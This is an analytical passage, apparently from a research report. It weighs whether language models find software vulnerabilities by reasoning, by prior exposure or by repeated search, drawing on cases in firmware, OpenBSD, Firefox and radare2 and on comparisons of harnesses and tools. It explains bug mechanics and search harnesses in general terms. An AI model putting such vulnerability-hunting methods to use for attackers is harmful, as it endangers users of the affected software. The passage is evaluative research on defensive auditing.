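GPT-5.4's training ended in August 2025, before any of the test flaws became public, so recall is unlikely to explain its improvement. With the playbook, the share of its findings that qualified as serious flaws also rose from 10.7% to 27.1%, a much larger increase than the one in target flaws found. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent mainly learned from the playbook how to assess what it found.

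The playbook that GLM-5.1 developed also helped other models. Together with a short supplement adapted to each model, it raised the success rate of Qwen3.6-27B from 2.4% to 6.5%, and that of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, from 1.1% to 4.6%.

This is good evidence of transfer from older flaws to newer ones and from one model to another, but not of transfer between platforms. The flaws came from ten package ecosystems, the online collections where programmers download libraries for a language, and the researchers didn't exclude any ecosystem from the earlier audits. JavaScript's npm supplied 19.6% of the training flaws and 32.3% of the test flaws, while the share from Java's Maven fell from 19.2% to about 5%. About a quarter of the test projects had also appeared in training.

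Researchers could test this directly by developing one playbook on Python projects and another on Go projects, then trying both on each language. If the Python playbook helped almost as much on Go as the Go playbook did, the useful part would probably be the general procedure. If it didn't help on Go, the useful part would probably be knowledge of Python's libraries and typical mistakes. The playbooks contain both kinds of advice, so the present results don't show which kind helped.

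### An 18-year-old flaw in server firmware

Few programmers ever work on firmware, the software built into a device. A server's firmware starts before its operating system. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) reports a flaw in EDK II, an open-source project that most server firmware is built on. The flaw is in the code that lets a machine load its operating system over a network.

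Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 with a review system built on its Gemini models, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). An unreleased Anthropic model found it independently in early September, working from the code alone, without crash records or testing tools. The project didn't publish its advisory until October 22.

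*Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the flawed code copies network error messages into a 504-byte field. When a message is too long, the code should copy only what still fits, but it uses the length of the part that doesn't fit. It also moves its position forward by the wrong amount after each piece. Recognising the flaw required connecting the field's size, the faulty arithmetic, and the fact that an outside message can be longer than the field. According to Faisal's retelling of Anthropic's account, maintainers had revised the code four times, and neither auditors nor fuzzing projects had noticed the problem.

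Recall is very unlikely here, because both models found the flaw before anyone had published it. The other grades of exposure are possible, since a model trained on public text could have learned about the codebase, the platform, the language and the bug class. The faulty code dates from April 2008, and most hardware makers build their firmware on EDK II. *PixieFail*, Quarkslab's public account of nine flaws disclosed in the same networking package in January 2024, also explains step by step how a machine starts over a network. The code is in C, and copying too much data into a fixed space is one of the best-known bug classes.

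EDK II is therefore specialised but not unfamiliar. Few people have the expertise to audit it, but its source and a detailed account of its earlier flaws are freely available. The networking package had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023. That neglect may explain the flaw's survival better than any difficulty in understanding the code, and it doesn't make the code harder for a model to read.

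The case shows that a platform with few human experts isn't necessarily hard for a model, but we can't tell from it how much the models relied on reasoning. The faulty arithmetic was all in one copying loop, so finding it didn't require tracing state through distant parts of the firmware. We also don't know how many other firmware flaws the models missed. Google's specialists built a system that filtered the candidates before an engineer saw them, so the discovery reflects their knowledge of firmware as well as the models'.

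Human expertise played a similar part when Microsoft used its Security Copilot assistant to look for flaws in three open-source bootloaders, programs that load an operating system. The team focused on the code that reads file systems because such code often has vulnerabilities. They estimated that the tool saved about a week of work. Two of the bootloaders, U-Boot and Barebox, are common in embedded devices, but their source code is also public.

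Large counts of discoveries have the same limitation. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers by November 2, 2026, all in open-source software. Discoveries in closed products such as Windows broaden the evidence, but a closed product can still be one of the most thoroughly documented platforms.

### What would count as an unfamiliar platform?

Schneier and Lie's prediction concerns software much further from public view, such as industrial control systems. They offer no measurements, and they qualify the prediction by saying that an expert in one of these fields could supply the knowledge the model lacks and still benefit from its reasoning.

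Researchers could test this by planting the same flaws in matched programs for a familiar platform and an industrial controller. They could run the controller test twice, once with the controller's manual to supply the missing knowledge and once without it. The detection rates below are invented.

| Platform | What the model can read | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Code | 60% |
| Industrial controller | Code | 30% |
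| Industrial controller | Code and manual | 55% |

The manual closes 25 points of the 30-point gap, so most of the model's difficulty came from lacking facts that it could learn during the run. Its ability to reason about the code would have carried over. If the rate had stayed at 30% with the manual, the model would have needed something it couldn't get from reading, such as long practice with the controller's language. The researchers would also have to test the model with the familiar platform's manual, to check whether extra documentation helps on any platform.

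The cleanest test would use a platform released after the model's training cutoff, because the training data couldn't include its code, manual or past flaws. But its designers would still have borrowed from older systems. A new language may use the same loops and memory rules as C, and a new controller may use a network protocol from the 1970s. Researchers would have to record what the platform shares with its predecessors and choose flaws that depend on the new parts.

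## What do discoveries in real software show?

When a model finds a previously unreported flaw in real software, it can't have read a report of that flaw, as it might have for a flaw in a benchmark. But the people who publish these discoveries usually choose the software, the kind of flaw and the examples, which limits what we can learn from the discoveries about reasoning and prior exposure.

### What does a zero-day rule out?

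A zero-day is unknown to the software's maintainers, but other people may have come across it. Someone may have described a crash it caused on a forum without realising that it affected security, or fixed the same mistake in another project that had copied the code.

A zero-day can also closely resemble a flaw that is already public. *ANT-2026-14WRNADB · torvalds/linux*, an entry in Anthropic's public list of finds, describes a flaw in ksmbd, the part of Linux on which Heelan had tested o3. The code counts the requests using a client's connection to a shared folder, but it could free the folder's settings before that count reached zero, while other requests still needed them. Finding the flaw required connecting the code that disconnects a client with the code that handles requests at the same moment.

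This is a cross-function flaw, but it follows the same pattern as the logoff flaw that o3 found in 2025, in which the code freed a user's record while another connection was still using it. Heelan's article had been public for more than nine months when Anthropic reported the new flaw in March 2026. If the model had seen the article, that would have been a good reason to check what else ksmbd frees too early. But a model with no prior exposure to ksmbd could also have worked out the flaw from the code, and its bug report might have looked exactly the same.

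The person at Anthropic who reported the flaw also wrote a fix, which Linux included within two weeks. According to the entry, Claude found the flaw by analysing the code, and nobody had yet triggered it in a running system.

### How Opus 4.6 arrived at three flaws

According to Carlini and colleagues, Opus 4.6 first tried fuzzing GhostScript and then analyzing it manually, but neither produced anything significant. It then searched the project's history and found the earlier security fix, which led it to the flaw.

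That fix gave the model much of the answer by showing what kind of call needed protection. The model still had to find another call, in a different place, that lacked the same protection.

The OpenSC search also began with fuzzing and manual analysis, and both failed again. The model then looked for risky functions and found several consecutive uses of `strcat`, which is widely considered unsafe because it appends one string to another without checking whether there is room. To recognise the flaw, the model had to compare the size of the buffer with the combined length of all the strings. Fuzzers had rarely reached that line because the program runs it only when many conditions are met, but those conditions don't make the flaw hard to see when reading the code.

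The CGIF flaw is better evidence of reasoning. It comes from the assumption that compressed data is always smaller than the original. The library's compression method, LZW, keeps a fixed-size table of patterns it has already seen. When the table is full, LZW adds a "clear" marker to its output, which can make the output longer than the input. Carlini and colleagues point out that a test suite could run every line and branch of CGIF without exposing the flaw, because the flaw depends on a particular sequence of operations.

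The model very likely learned how LZW works from its training data, since the method is old and well documented. But it still had to find that this library relied on an assumption that does not always hold for LZW.

### OpenBSD's impossible condition

Mythos Preview's best-known discovery is a 27-year-old flaw in how OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, handles TCP. TCP is a protocol that numbers the bytes it sends so the receiver can confirm which have arrived. An extension called SACK lets the receiver confirm separate ranges of bytes, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps between those ranges.

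Carlini and colleagues describe three facts that the model connected. The code checks that the end of a confirmed range is valid, but doesn't check the start. If one confirmation removes the only gap on the list and also adds a new one, the code writes through a null pointer and the system crashes. The code decides which of two byte numbers comes first by subtracting one from the other, a method that works only if the numbers are less than 2³¹ (about 2 billion) apart.

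The missing check is usually harmless. The crash also looks impossible, because the range would have to start before the gap and after the last confirmed byte. The gap comes before that byte, so no number on an ordinary number line can meet both conditions.

TCP's sequence numbers, however, wrap around like the hours on a clock. Suppose one hour counts as "before" another if moving clockwise from the first to the second takes less than six hours. One o'clock is then before three. But eight o'clock is both after three and before one, because the trips from three to eight and from eight to one each take five hours. OpenBSD's comparison has the same property, and a check on the start of the range would have kept such numbers out.

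This find is stronger evidence of reasoning than the GhostScript or OpenSC flaws. A model that only looked for typical signs of a vulnerability could have noticed the missing check, but recognizing the flaw also required understanding why the check mattered. All three facts concern the handling of one kind of message, so the hard part was combining them rather than finding them in a large project.

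Prior exposure may still have helped. Integer overflow is a common type of bug, SACK has been a public standard since 1996, and the training data probably included other systems' versions of the same code. Training on a version with the check might have made it easier for the model to detect that the check was missing from OpenBSD.

A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library for processing video, has a similar structure. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each part of the picture. In the table, 65,535 means that no slice owns that part yet, but the code that counts slices has no upper limit, so a slice can end up with that number. Finding the flaw required connecting the table's starting value, the small size of its entries and the larger size of the slice counter. The mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability.

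The age of a flaw is a poor measure of how hard it is to recognise. The EDK II flaw that Anthropic reported lasted 18 years, even though its faulty arithmetic was all in one loop. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* quotes Nicholas Carlini, who said at a 2026 conference that he had never found a remotely exploitable Linux overflow of the kind it describes before using language models, and now had "a bunch". This suggests the models contributed something an experienced researcher lacked, possibly patience, knowledge or reasoning.

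### Firefox and the problem of old CVEs

In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) first asked Opus 4.6 to find known flaws in old versions of Firefox, and it found a high percentage of them. Because some of those flaws may have been in its training data, and recall could have affected the result, they then asked it to look for new flaws in the current version.

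That removed the problem of recall, but the old flaws could also have been informative. Ben Asher and colleagues do not report separate detection rates for flaws from before and after the training cutoff.

The search for new flaws covered nearly 6,000 C++ files and produced 112 reports. The work led to 22 CVEs in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Some of the other reports described real bugs that had no effect on security. A crash detector can confirm that a program has malfunctioned, but someone still has to decide whether the bug breaks a security rule.

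The model's first find was a use-after-free in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which it reported after twenty minutes. Ben Asher and colleagues don't describe the code between the step that frees the memory and the step that uses it, so we can't tell how far apart those steps were. Mozilla's confirmation makes Firefox one of the best-documented successes, but the case is weak evidence about how the model succeeded.

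### Five platforms in October 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reports that an unreleased model found flaws in Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux, and combined them into five working attacks. Combining flaws is a different skill from finding them. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) reports that the Chrome attack used four flaws, with two in the JavaScript engine and its protections, one in a storage feature and one in a sign-in feature.

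These features are far apart in Chrome's code, but each flaw could still have been confined to a small piece of code, like the reversed comparison in XNU. Two of the four flaws belong to classes that usually require thinking about the order of events. The storage flaw was a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first, and the sign-in flaw was another use-after-free. Both classes are thoroughly documented, as are all five platforms.

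The October finds include flaws in Windows, which is closed-source, and far outnumber the flaws used in the five attacks. Anthropic reported 62 high- or critical-severity flaws in Chrome alone that were assigned CVEs and fixed.

### What people supplied and who confirmed the flaws

| Finds | What people supplied | Confirmation from outside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| GhostScript, OpenSC and CGIF | The projects, a focus on memory errors, debuggers and fuzzers | Public repairs in all three projects |
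| OpenBSD | A short prompt and a file to start from | OpenBSD's repair |
| Firefox | The browser, the part to search first, and tools for checking results | Mozilla's review and repairs |
| The five platforms | "Initial prompting", with no account of each human step | Credits from Apple, Google and Microsoft for some of the flaws |

The February repairs are easy to check because a message on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) links to public code changes that appear to fix each of the three flaws. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* reports that either Anthropic's team or an outside researcher validated each of the more than 500 flaws in the larger set.

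For the October finds, Google's release notes credit "Xinyang Ge of Anthropic, assisted by Claude" with some of the 62 Chrome flaws. The Hacker News found no public record of the Android repair and reports that the CVE record for the Windows flaw doesn't name who found it. However, a copy of Microsoft's advisory in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, credits two Microsoft teams as well as Milad Nasr of Anthropic and Calif.io "with Claude". The advisory doesn't explain how they divided the work or whether Microsoft's teams had found the flaw independently.

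These records confirm that the flaws were real, but they don't show how the model found them. Anthropic describes "little human involvement" in the October work, but readers can't check this. Even a small human choice can make the reasoning easier. For example, Ben Asher and colleagues began with Firefox's JavaScript engine partly because it can be analysed in isolation, so the model didn't have to follow state through the rest of the browser.

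### Three models, one shared finding

The security vendor Echo gave Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 the same code and harness, and found very little overlap in the flaws they found (Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*). The targets were two Java libraries and one JavaScript package, all widely used. Echo hasn't named them because the maintainers are still dealing with the reports. If models found flaws mainly by following the code, we might expect different models to find many of the same ones.

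The models produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and problems that no outside input could reach, which left 121 issues. All three models found one of these issues, two models found another 20, and only one model found each of the remaining 100. Echo's co-founder uses the result to argue that companies need continuous validation and patching, so Echo has an interest in making the problem look large.

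The low overlap could come from different knowledge, since each model had different training data, or from different reasoning, if one model follows certain kinds of connection better than another. Chance could also produce these numbers. Suppose the projects contained 288 issues and each model independently had a one-in-six chance of finding any given issue.

| Issues found by | Echo's result | Expected by chance |
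|---|---|---|
| One model | 100 | 100 |
| Two models | 20 | 20 |
| All three models | 1 | 1.3 |
| No model | Unknown | 167 |

The fit is only limited evidence for the assumption, because 288 and one in six are the values that make the first two rows match, and only the third row tests it. Still, three equally skilled models with the same knowledge could have produced Echo's result if each search missed most of the issues at random.

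Other evidence suggests that chance matters a lot. In Heelan's test, o3 found the Kerberos flaw in only 8 of 100 runs, although its instructions, knowledge and reasoning ability were the same in each.

But chance may not fully explain this. Some issues are easier to find than others, so the models should have agreed more often than the table predicts. Perhaps differences between the models cancelled out this effect, but one shared issue is far too little evidence to tell. The models may also have done different amounts of work. Mythos's search cost about $303, compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3, although part of that gap probably reflects the models' different prices.

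The models sometimes found the same issue but disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability or how severe it was. GLM-5.3 rated one issue in the JavaScript package critical and Mythos rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol treated it as documented behaviour and therefore not a vulnerability. After testing, Echo rated it low. Of the 121 issues, the models rated 55 high or critical, and only 31 of those kept that rating after testing.

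Echo could separate these causes by running each model several times. If two Mythos runs overlapped no more than a Mythos run and a GLM-5.3 run, chance could explain the pattern. If runs of the same model overlapped much more, Echo could show each model the code behind the issues it had consistently missed. If a model still missed an issue, Echo could give it a relevant fact about the library. A model that then found the issue had probably lacked that knowledge. If it still failed with every relevant fact, it had probably failed to connect them.

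Mitchell's article mentions no repeated runs.

### The radare2 maintainer's account

Most published discoveries are in well-known software, and the companies that make the models often publish them. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) is useful because it comes from someone who received the reports, the main maintainer of radare2, a free tool for taking compiled programs apart. pancake maintains more than a million lines of code as a hobby. In October 2026, pancake applied to Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects and received 372 reports two weeks later.

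pancake tested the reports and saw no false positives. They covered memory errors, but also authentication bypasses, path traversal and mistakes in program logic. One concerned an option that should have restricted what a patch file could do but still let it run commands. A flaw like this needn't cause a crash. To recognise it, a reader has to connect what the option promises with what the code allows.

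Before the 372 reports, pancake had spent years testing the project with fuzzers and memory checkers, and had fixed everything found earlier in 2026 through a separate OpenAI programme. The reports therefore can't be dismissed as easy flaws in code that nobody had examined.

The account gives less clear evidence about whether the model understands the software. Anthropic's proposed repairs often fixed a symptom rather than the cause, or missed design decisions that affected the right solution. They also left similar bugs in nearby code. A model can connect enough facts to make a program fail without understanding how the program is supposed to work. But choosing a repair is a different task from finding a flaw, so a poor repair doesn't prove that the model found the flaw by matching a pattern.

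pancake credits much of the success to Anthropic's private harness, which built the program with memory checks and verified each finding. The prompt probably helped too. pancake had written it with another model, GPT-6.1, and thinks it led Mythos to some obscure parts of the code. The maintainer's knowledge of the project may therefore have reached the model through the prompt.

radare2 is less prominent than Firefox, but its source code is public and security researchers know it well. Its code and past bug reports may well have been in the training data. The account makes it less likely that models succeed only on the most famous projects, but it doesn't show what would happen on software that the training data barely covered.

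### What counts of discoveries leave out

Schneier and Lie wrote that the announcement of Mythos Preview came with a "barrage of hair-raising anecdotes". Such anecdotes can be accurate and still give the wrong impression of a typical find. Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws and only 50 require facts from distant parts of the code. If a company describes the three most surprising ones, all three may come from those 50, and readers would see only complicated flaws although 95% of the finds were simpler. Carlini and colleagues chose their three February examples to demonstrate the advantages of language models over other tools, so they aren't a random sample of the 500.

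The larger totals also depend on which bugs researchers chose to look for. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors because tools can check them easily. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, in which software breaks implicit rules about how it should work, rarely trigger failures that automated tools detect. A search that relies on crashes will therefore undercount logic bugs, even if the model is good at recognising them. Newer searches are broader. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports findings from 25 projects, including protections that the software had silently disabled.

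As of May 22, 2026, Anthropic had used the model to find 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source projects, according to figures published by The Decoder, a technology news site. Outside security firms had reviewed only 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or about 91%. Anthropic's policy was to send reviewers the most severe candidates first, so the rate might differ for the remaining candidates, which numbered roughly 21,000.

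Anthropic knew of repairs for 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had disclosed by November 2. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck counted only 217 repairs. Maintainers sometimes publish a repair without an advisory, which may explain part of the difference. Neither count measures how many reports are correct, because a busy maintainer may take months to repair a real flaw.

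Nobody knows how many flaws the projects contained, so none of these figures is a detection rate, and there are only hints about how many flaws the models missed. When pancake used other models to investigate the radare2 reports, the count grew from 372 to about 1,500 findings, although that total includes duplicates and problems that would need a redesign. pancake also notes that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 flaws found with Mythos, weeks after Opus 4.6 had searched nearly 6,000 of the browser's files. Most of those flaws were probably there during the earlier search, though the later one may have covered more of the browser.

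The published finds also lack a matched comparison with unfamiliar software, so even thousands of flaws in popular projects would be consistent with either reasoning or prior exposure. A better study would compare a famous project with an obscure one of similar size, language and quality. Independent auditors would search the same frozen versions as the model, because they can't find a flaw that maintainers have already fixed. If the auditors found 50 flaws in each project, and the model had found 30 of those in the famous one and 15 in the obscure one, its detection rates would be 60% and 30%. Carlini and colleagues already publish cryptographic fingerprints of some undisclosed finds. The same method could prove that the model's list existed before the auditors revealed theirs.

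The auditors would also miss some flaws, probably including many that the model had missed, so both detection rates would tend to be too high. The difference between the two rates would still be useful if the auditors searched both projects equally well, but that would be hard to arrange because human experts also know famous software better.

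## How much of the success comes from repeated attempts and testing?

Search is a third contributor to success, alongside reasoning and prior exposure to the software. A model that finds a flaw may have tried hundreds of times. Search covers how many attempts the model makes, where each attempt starts, and how the harness tests the results.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw in one attempt, and its attempts are independent. The chance that it misses the flaw 100 times in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so its chance of finding the flaw at least once in 100 attempts is about 87%. A model with only a 0.2% chance per attempt would do about as well with 1,000 attempts. Someone who knew only that both models had found the flaw couldn't tell that one was ten times as likely to find it in a single attempt.

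### Attempts that fail together

Separate runs on the same flaw with the same prompt are close to independent. o3 found the Kerberos flaw in ksmbd in 8 of 100 runs. At that rate, it would have about a 57% chance of finding the flaw at least once in ten runs.

An average success rate across many flaws can hide very unequal chances of finding each one. Every attempt uses the same trained model, and usually the same prompt and tools. If finding a flaw requires a fact that the model lacks and can't look up, every attempt will miss it. The figures below are invented.

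| How an average of 2% could arise | Flaws found in 1 attempt | Flaws found in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every flaw has a 2% chance | 2% | 87% |
| Half the flaws have a 4% chance, the rest none | 2% | 49% |
| A tenth of the flaws have a 20% chance, the rest none | 2% | 10% |

A study that tried each flaw only once couldn't distinguish these cases.

Repeated runs also multiply false alarms. In Heelan's test, o3 raised 28 false alarms along with its 8 correct reports. Ten times as many runs would give about 80 correct reports and 280 false ones, and a person would have to read all 360. An oracle that accepted 90% of correct reports and only 1% of false ones would leave about 72 correct reports and 3 false ones to read.

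Search can succeed with hardly any understanding of the code if the oracle is good enough, as it does in fuzzing. Opus 4.6 also found its crash in the obfuscated `crackaddr` by trying inputs. Finding a crash is therefore weak evidence of either reasoning or prior exposure.

### A separate run for every file

In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Ptacek describes how Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini searches a project with Claude Code. A short script starts a separate run from each source file, always with the same request to find a vulnerability. Carlini then gives each report to a fresh run to check whether the flaw is real. Ptacek puts the success rate at almost 100%, which presumably means that nearly all the reports that passed the check were correct, not that the method finds nearly every flaw.

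Starting each run from a different file sends it along a different path through the code, so a run that starts near the vulnerable function may read it when the others never would. This can raise the chance of finding a flaw from zero to a small one, which repeated runs can then increase.

The fresh check is useful, but it uses the same model, so it may repeat the mistake that led to the report. Liu and Gao's results are encouraging because models given notes that falsely said the code lacked a check often looked for it and found it. Running the program still provides better evidence than a second reading.

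*Finding Bugs using LLMs* (Felsing, 2026) describes a script at the database company Materialize that also starts a fresh session for each unit of code.

*OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes a system that narrows the search before a model reads any code. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, static analysis reduced 15,232 functions to the 390 that outside input could reach. With the same total number of attempts, each remaining function would get about 39 times as many. But if the analysis wrongly discards a vulnerable function, more attempts on the others won't find the flaw.

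In early trials, Korda and Evron found that a model often missed flaws when it considered only one way an attacker might proceed. Their prompt now requires the model to consider several ways before ruling a flaw out. The system then tries to reproduce each remaining candidate in an isolated environment to determine whether the flaw is real.

### Eleven tools on whole projects

More elaborate systems don't always search better. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared five specialised methods that use language models, two general coding agents and four traditional analysis tools. It measured detection on 265 known flaws in C, C++ and Java projects, and false alarms on 24 current projects or parts of projects. The totals in the table differ because some tools cover only certain languages or bug classes.

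| Tool | Type | Known flaws found | False alarms among sampled reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | General agent | 192 of 265 (72%) | 103 of 131 (79%) |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | General agent | 165 of 265 (62%) | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| INFERROI (GPT-5.4) | Specialised | 33 of 50 (66%) | 338 of 352 (96%) |
| IRIS (GPT-5.4) | Specialised | 33 of 105 (31%) | 211 of 268 (79%) |
| LLMDFA (GPT-5.4) | Specialised | 1 of 39 (3%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
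| RepoAudit (GPT-5.4) | Specialised | 2 of 110 (2%) | 395 of 414 (95%) |
| KNighter (GPT-5.4) | Specialised | 0 of 110 (0%) | 258 of 270 (96%) |
| SpotBugs | Traditional | 23 of 155 (15%) | 544 of 631 (86%) |
| CodeQL | Traditional | 37 of 265 (14%) | 704 of 829 (85%) |
| Semgrep | Traditional | 7 of 215 (3%) | 345 of 369 (93%) |
| Clang Static Analyzer | Traditional | 0 of 110 (0%) | 295 of 345 (86%) |

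In this comparison, the five specialised methods used the same model as Codex, and Codex found more of the flaws each method covers than the method itself did. RepoAudit found 2 of the 110 C and C++ flaws, and Codex found 66. IRIS found 33 of the 105 Java flaws it covers, and Codex found 60. INFERROI came closest, finding 33 of 50 flaws to Codex's 39, a difference that could be due to chance.

The model's training data was the same in all these comparisons, so prior exposure can't explain the gaps. The specialised methods seem to have restricted what the model could do. RepoAudit, for example, has the model describe possible routes through the code in a fixed format, then applies fixed rules to them. Many descriptions were incomplete, or the next step couldn't read them. RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 cost an average of $85 per current project, compared with about $5 for Codex, so a lack of spending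 wasn't the problem either.

When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the newer GPT-5.4 in IRIS, the system found 33 known flaws instead of 43, but it also raised far fewer warnings.

The false-alarm figures are somewhat uncertain because Codex labelled the reports, including its own. People checked up to five reports of each kind per tool and project, which should have covered all 44 of Codex's reports. Across all tools, they agreed with 94% of the labels they checked. Li and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Many of the known flaws may have been in the models' training data, but Li and colleagues found no sign in the models' sessions that the models had relied on CVE records or published fixes.

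About 63% of all false alarms came from treating a harmless operation as dangerous. Another 15% came from following the code through too few functions. In one case, Claude Code reported a memory leak because a function returned without freeing some memory, but its caller frees that memory. None of Codex's nine false alarms came from this second kind of mistake. Codex also used about 32 tool calls per report, compared with 21 for Claude Code, which may be why its reports were more reliable. But the two agents used different models, so the extra checking may not explain the whole difference.

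### Finding the code and judging it

The agents' misses mostly had a different cause, which was overlooking a relevant function or not examining the places where the program uses it. Li and colleagues attribute 40 of Codex's 44 misses in C and C++ to this, and 40 of Claude Code's 45. In one case, neither agent identified `nlmsg_new`, a Linux function that reserves memory, in a file of more than 17,000 lines. The Linux source code is public, so both models had probably seen this function in training. If so, that didn't help, because their searches didn't bring up the function.

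To test this explanation, the researchers gave four of the tools a list of the functions that reserve and free memory in each project. They then repeated the search for 50 memory leaks.

| Tool | Leaks found without the list | Leaks found with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 40 | 48 |
| Codex | 34 | 45 |
| CodeQL | 3 | 28 |
| RepoAudit | 0 | 24 |

Both agents found nearly every leak, so they could evidently judge most of the code once they knew what to look for. CodeQL, which contains no language model, improved the most, so a lack of information about the projects had been limiting it. Because the list both supplied knowledge and narrowed the search, we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

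Giving the model the relevant function is a stricter way to separate locating a flaw from judging it. The *slice* experiment came close to this, because static analysis did most of the locating. GPT-5 Mini kept the real ksmbd flaw among its candidates in every run, so a small model may be able to recognise a flaw that it would not have located by itself.

Tests that supply the function to examine can also make a model look better than it is. As the paired tests showed, a model that flags most vulnerable functions may also flag most repaired ones. Suppose a model flags 90% of vulnerable functions and 20% of safe ones. It would score well on a test containing only vulnerable functions, but in a project with 10,000 functions, 5 of them vulnerable, it would flag about 2,000 safe functions along with 4 or 5 vulnerable ones. These tests should therefore include the repaired version of each vulnerable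 function and a large sample of ordinary functions from the same project.

Schneier and Lie point out that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many false alarms Mythos raised before filtering. Anthropic (2026) defines the candidates in its public count as every distinct crash or hypothesis Claude produced, before triage. The outside firms' 91% confirmation rate only partly addresses the complaint, because the firms started with the most severe candidates.

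### Does the harness matter more than the model?

In an article for APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, security engineer Niels Provos argues that the ability to discover new flaws lies largely in the harness. He concludes that people can get this ability from ordinary commercial models, without access to Mythos.

Provos built a harness in which a coordinating agent reads a running journal of the investigation, never the code, and decides which specialised agent to start next. Each agent begins with an empty context and takes what it needs from the journal and other saved files, so a long investigation doesn't fill up the model's context window.

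In the replication Provos describes, Provos pointed the harness at old OpenBSD code after Anthropic had announced the flaw in its TCP handling. Provos also knew that code unusually well, having added it, with the flaw, to OpenBSD in 1998. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw by reading the code but couldn't confirm it. Opus 4.6 then confirmed it outside the harness, with some manual steering.

Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have recalled Anthropic's announcement, because the model came out on February 5, 2026, two months before Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, according to SC Media's *Anthropic* (2026). But choosing the right code out of a whole operating system removed most of the search. The replication is therefore evidence that cheaper models can judge this flaw, but it doesn't show much about whether they would have found it unaided.

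Later runs are better evidence for Provos's argument. The improved harness found unreported flaws in four widely used open-source projects that had all been fuzzed for years. In one library, GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw in which the code truncates a number before using it to allocate memory. Provos hasn't named the projects because the maintainers are still working on fixes.

These results show that several models can find new flaws with a good harness, but they don't establish that the harness matters more than the model. The GLM run and the earlier Opus run had different targets, so they aren't a controlled comparison of the two models. Provos also tried a smaller Qwen model, which couldn't operate the harness, and concedes that the quality of the model still matters. GLM 5.1 averaged 27 million tokens per investigation, compared with about 10 million for Opus or Sonnet, so it may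 have made up for weaker analysis with more search.

Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, report that Opus 4.6 found serious flaws without custom scaffolding or specialised prompts. But the model had fuzzers and other tools, and a script that starts a run from every file is a simple harness.

### Logic bugs, which rarely cause a crash

Repeated attempts are much less useful when no tool can detect success. In December 2026, Anthropic published a study of logic bugs, which break the implicit rules, or invariants, that software should follow. For example, a compression program should always be able to restore the original file. If it returns the wrong file without crashing, a memory checker won't detect the error.

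The study compared four methods:

- In agentic code review, the model reads the code, suggests possible flaws and tests them.
- In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to show that the code always obeys the rule, and any step it can't prove may point to a bug.
- In assisted fuzzing, the model writes checks for a program that tries large numbers of inputs.
- In symbolic execution, a tool follows the program with unknowns in place of particular values and works out which inputs could reach a given state.

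*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the benchmark of 21 repaired bugs in SQLite, image-png, zstd and Brotli. Claude Mythos 5 received the old code without the repair. It had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each. An input counted as a success if the old and repaired versions gave different results. In "blind" trials the model had to work out the invariant itself, while in "informed" trials the researchers supplied it.

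| Method | Bugs found, blind | Bugs found, informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Assisted fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

Giving the model the invariant nearly doubled its score for code review and more than doubled it for proofs. As with the memory leaks, the model could usually assess the code correctly once it was told what to check. The invariant may also hint at where the bug is, which probably made the search easier too.

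The simplest methods probably did best because they let the model keep the rule in its own words while reading the code. Fuzzing requires the model to turn the rule into an exact automatic check, and a fuzzer with a poor check can trigger the bug without detecting it. Even the 13 bugs credited to symbolic execution came from the model reading the source code, and the symbolic tool confirmed only two of them. Similarly, in the project-scale study, GPT-5.4 did worse with rigid procedures than with a general agent.

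The researchers assumed that a successful input came from correct reasoning about the broken rule. With up to 3,000 inputs per bug, some could have succeeded by chance. Submitting the same number of random inputs would show how often that happens.

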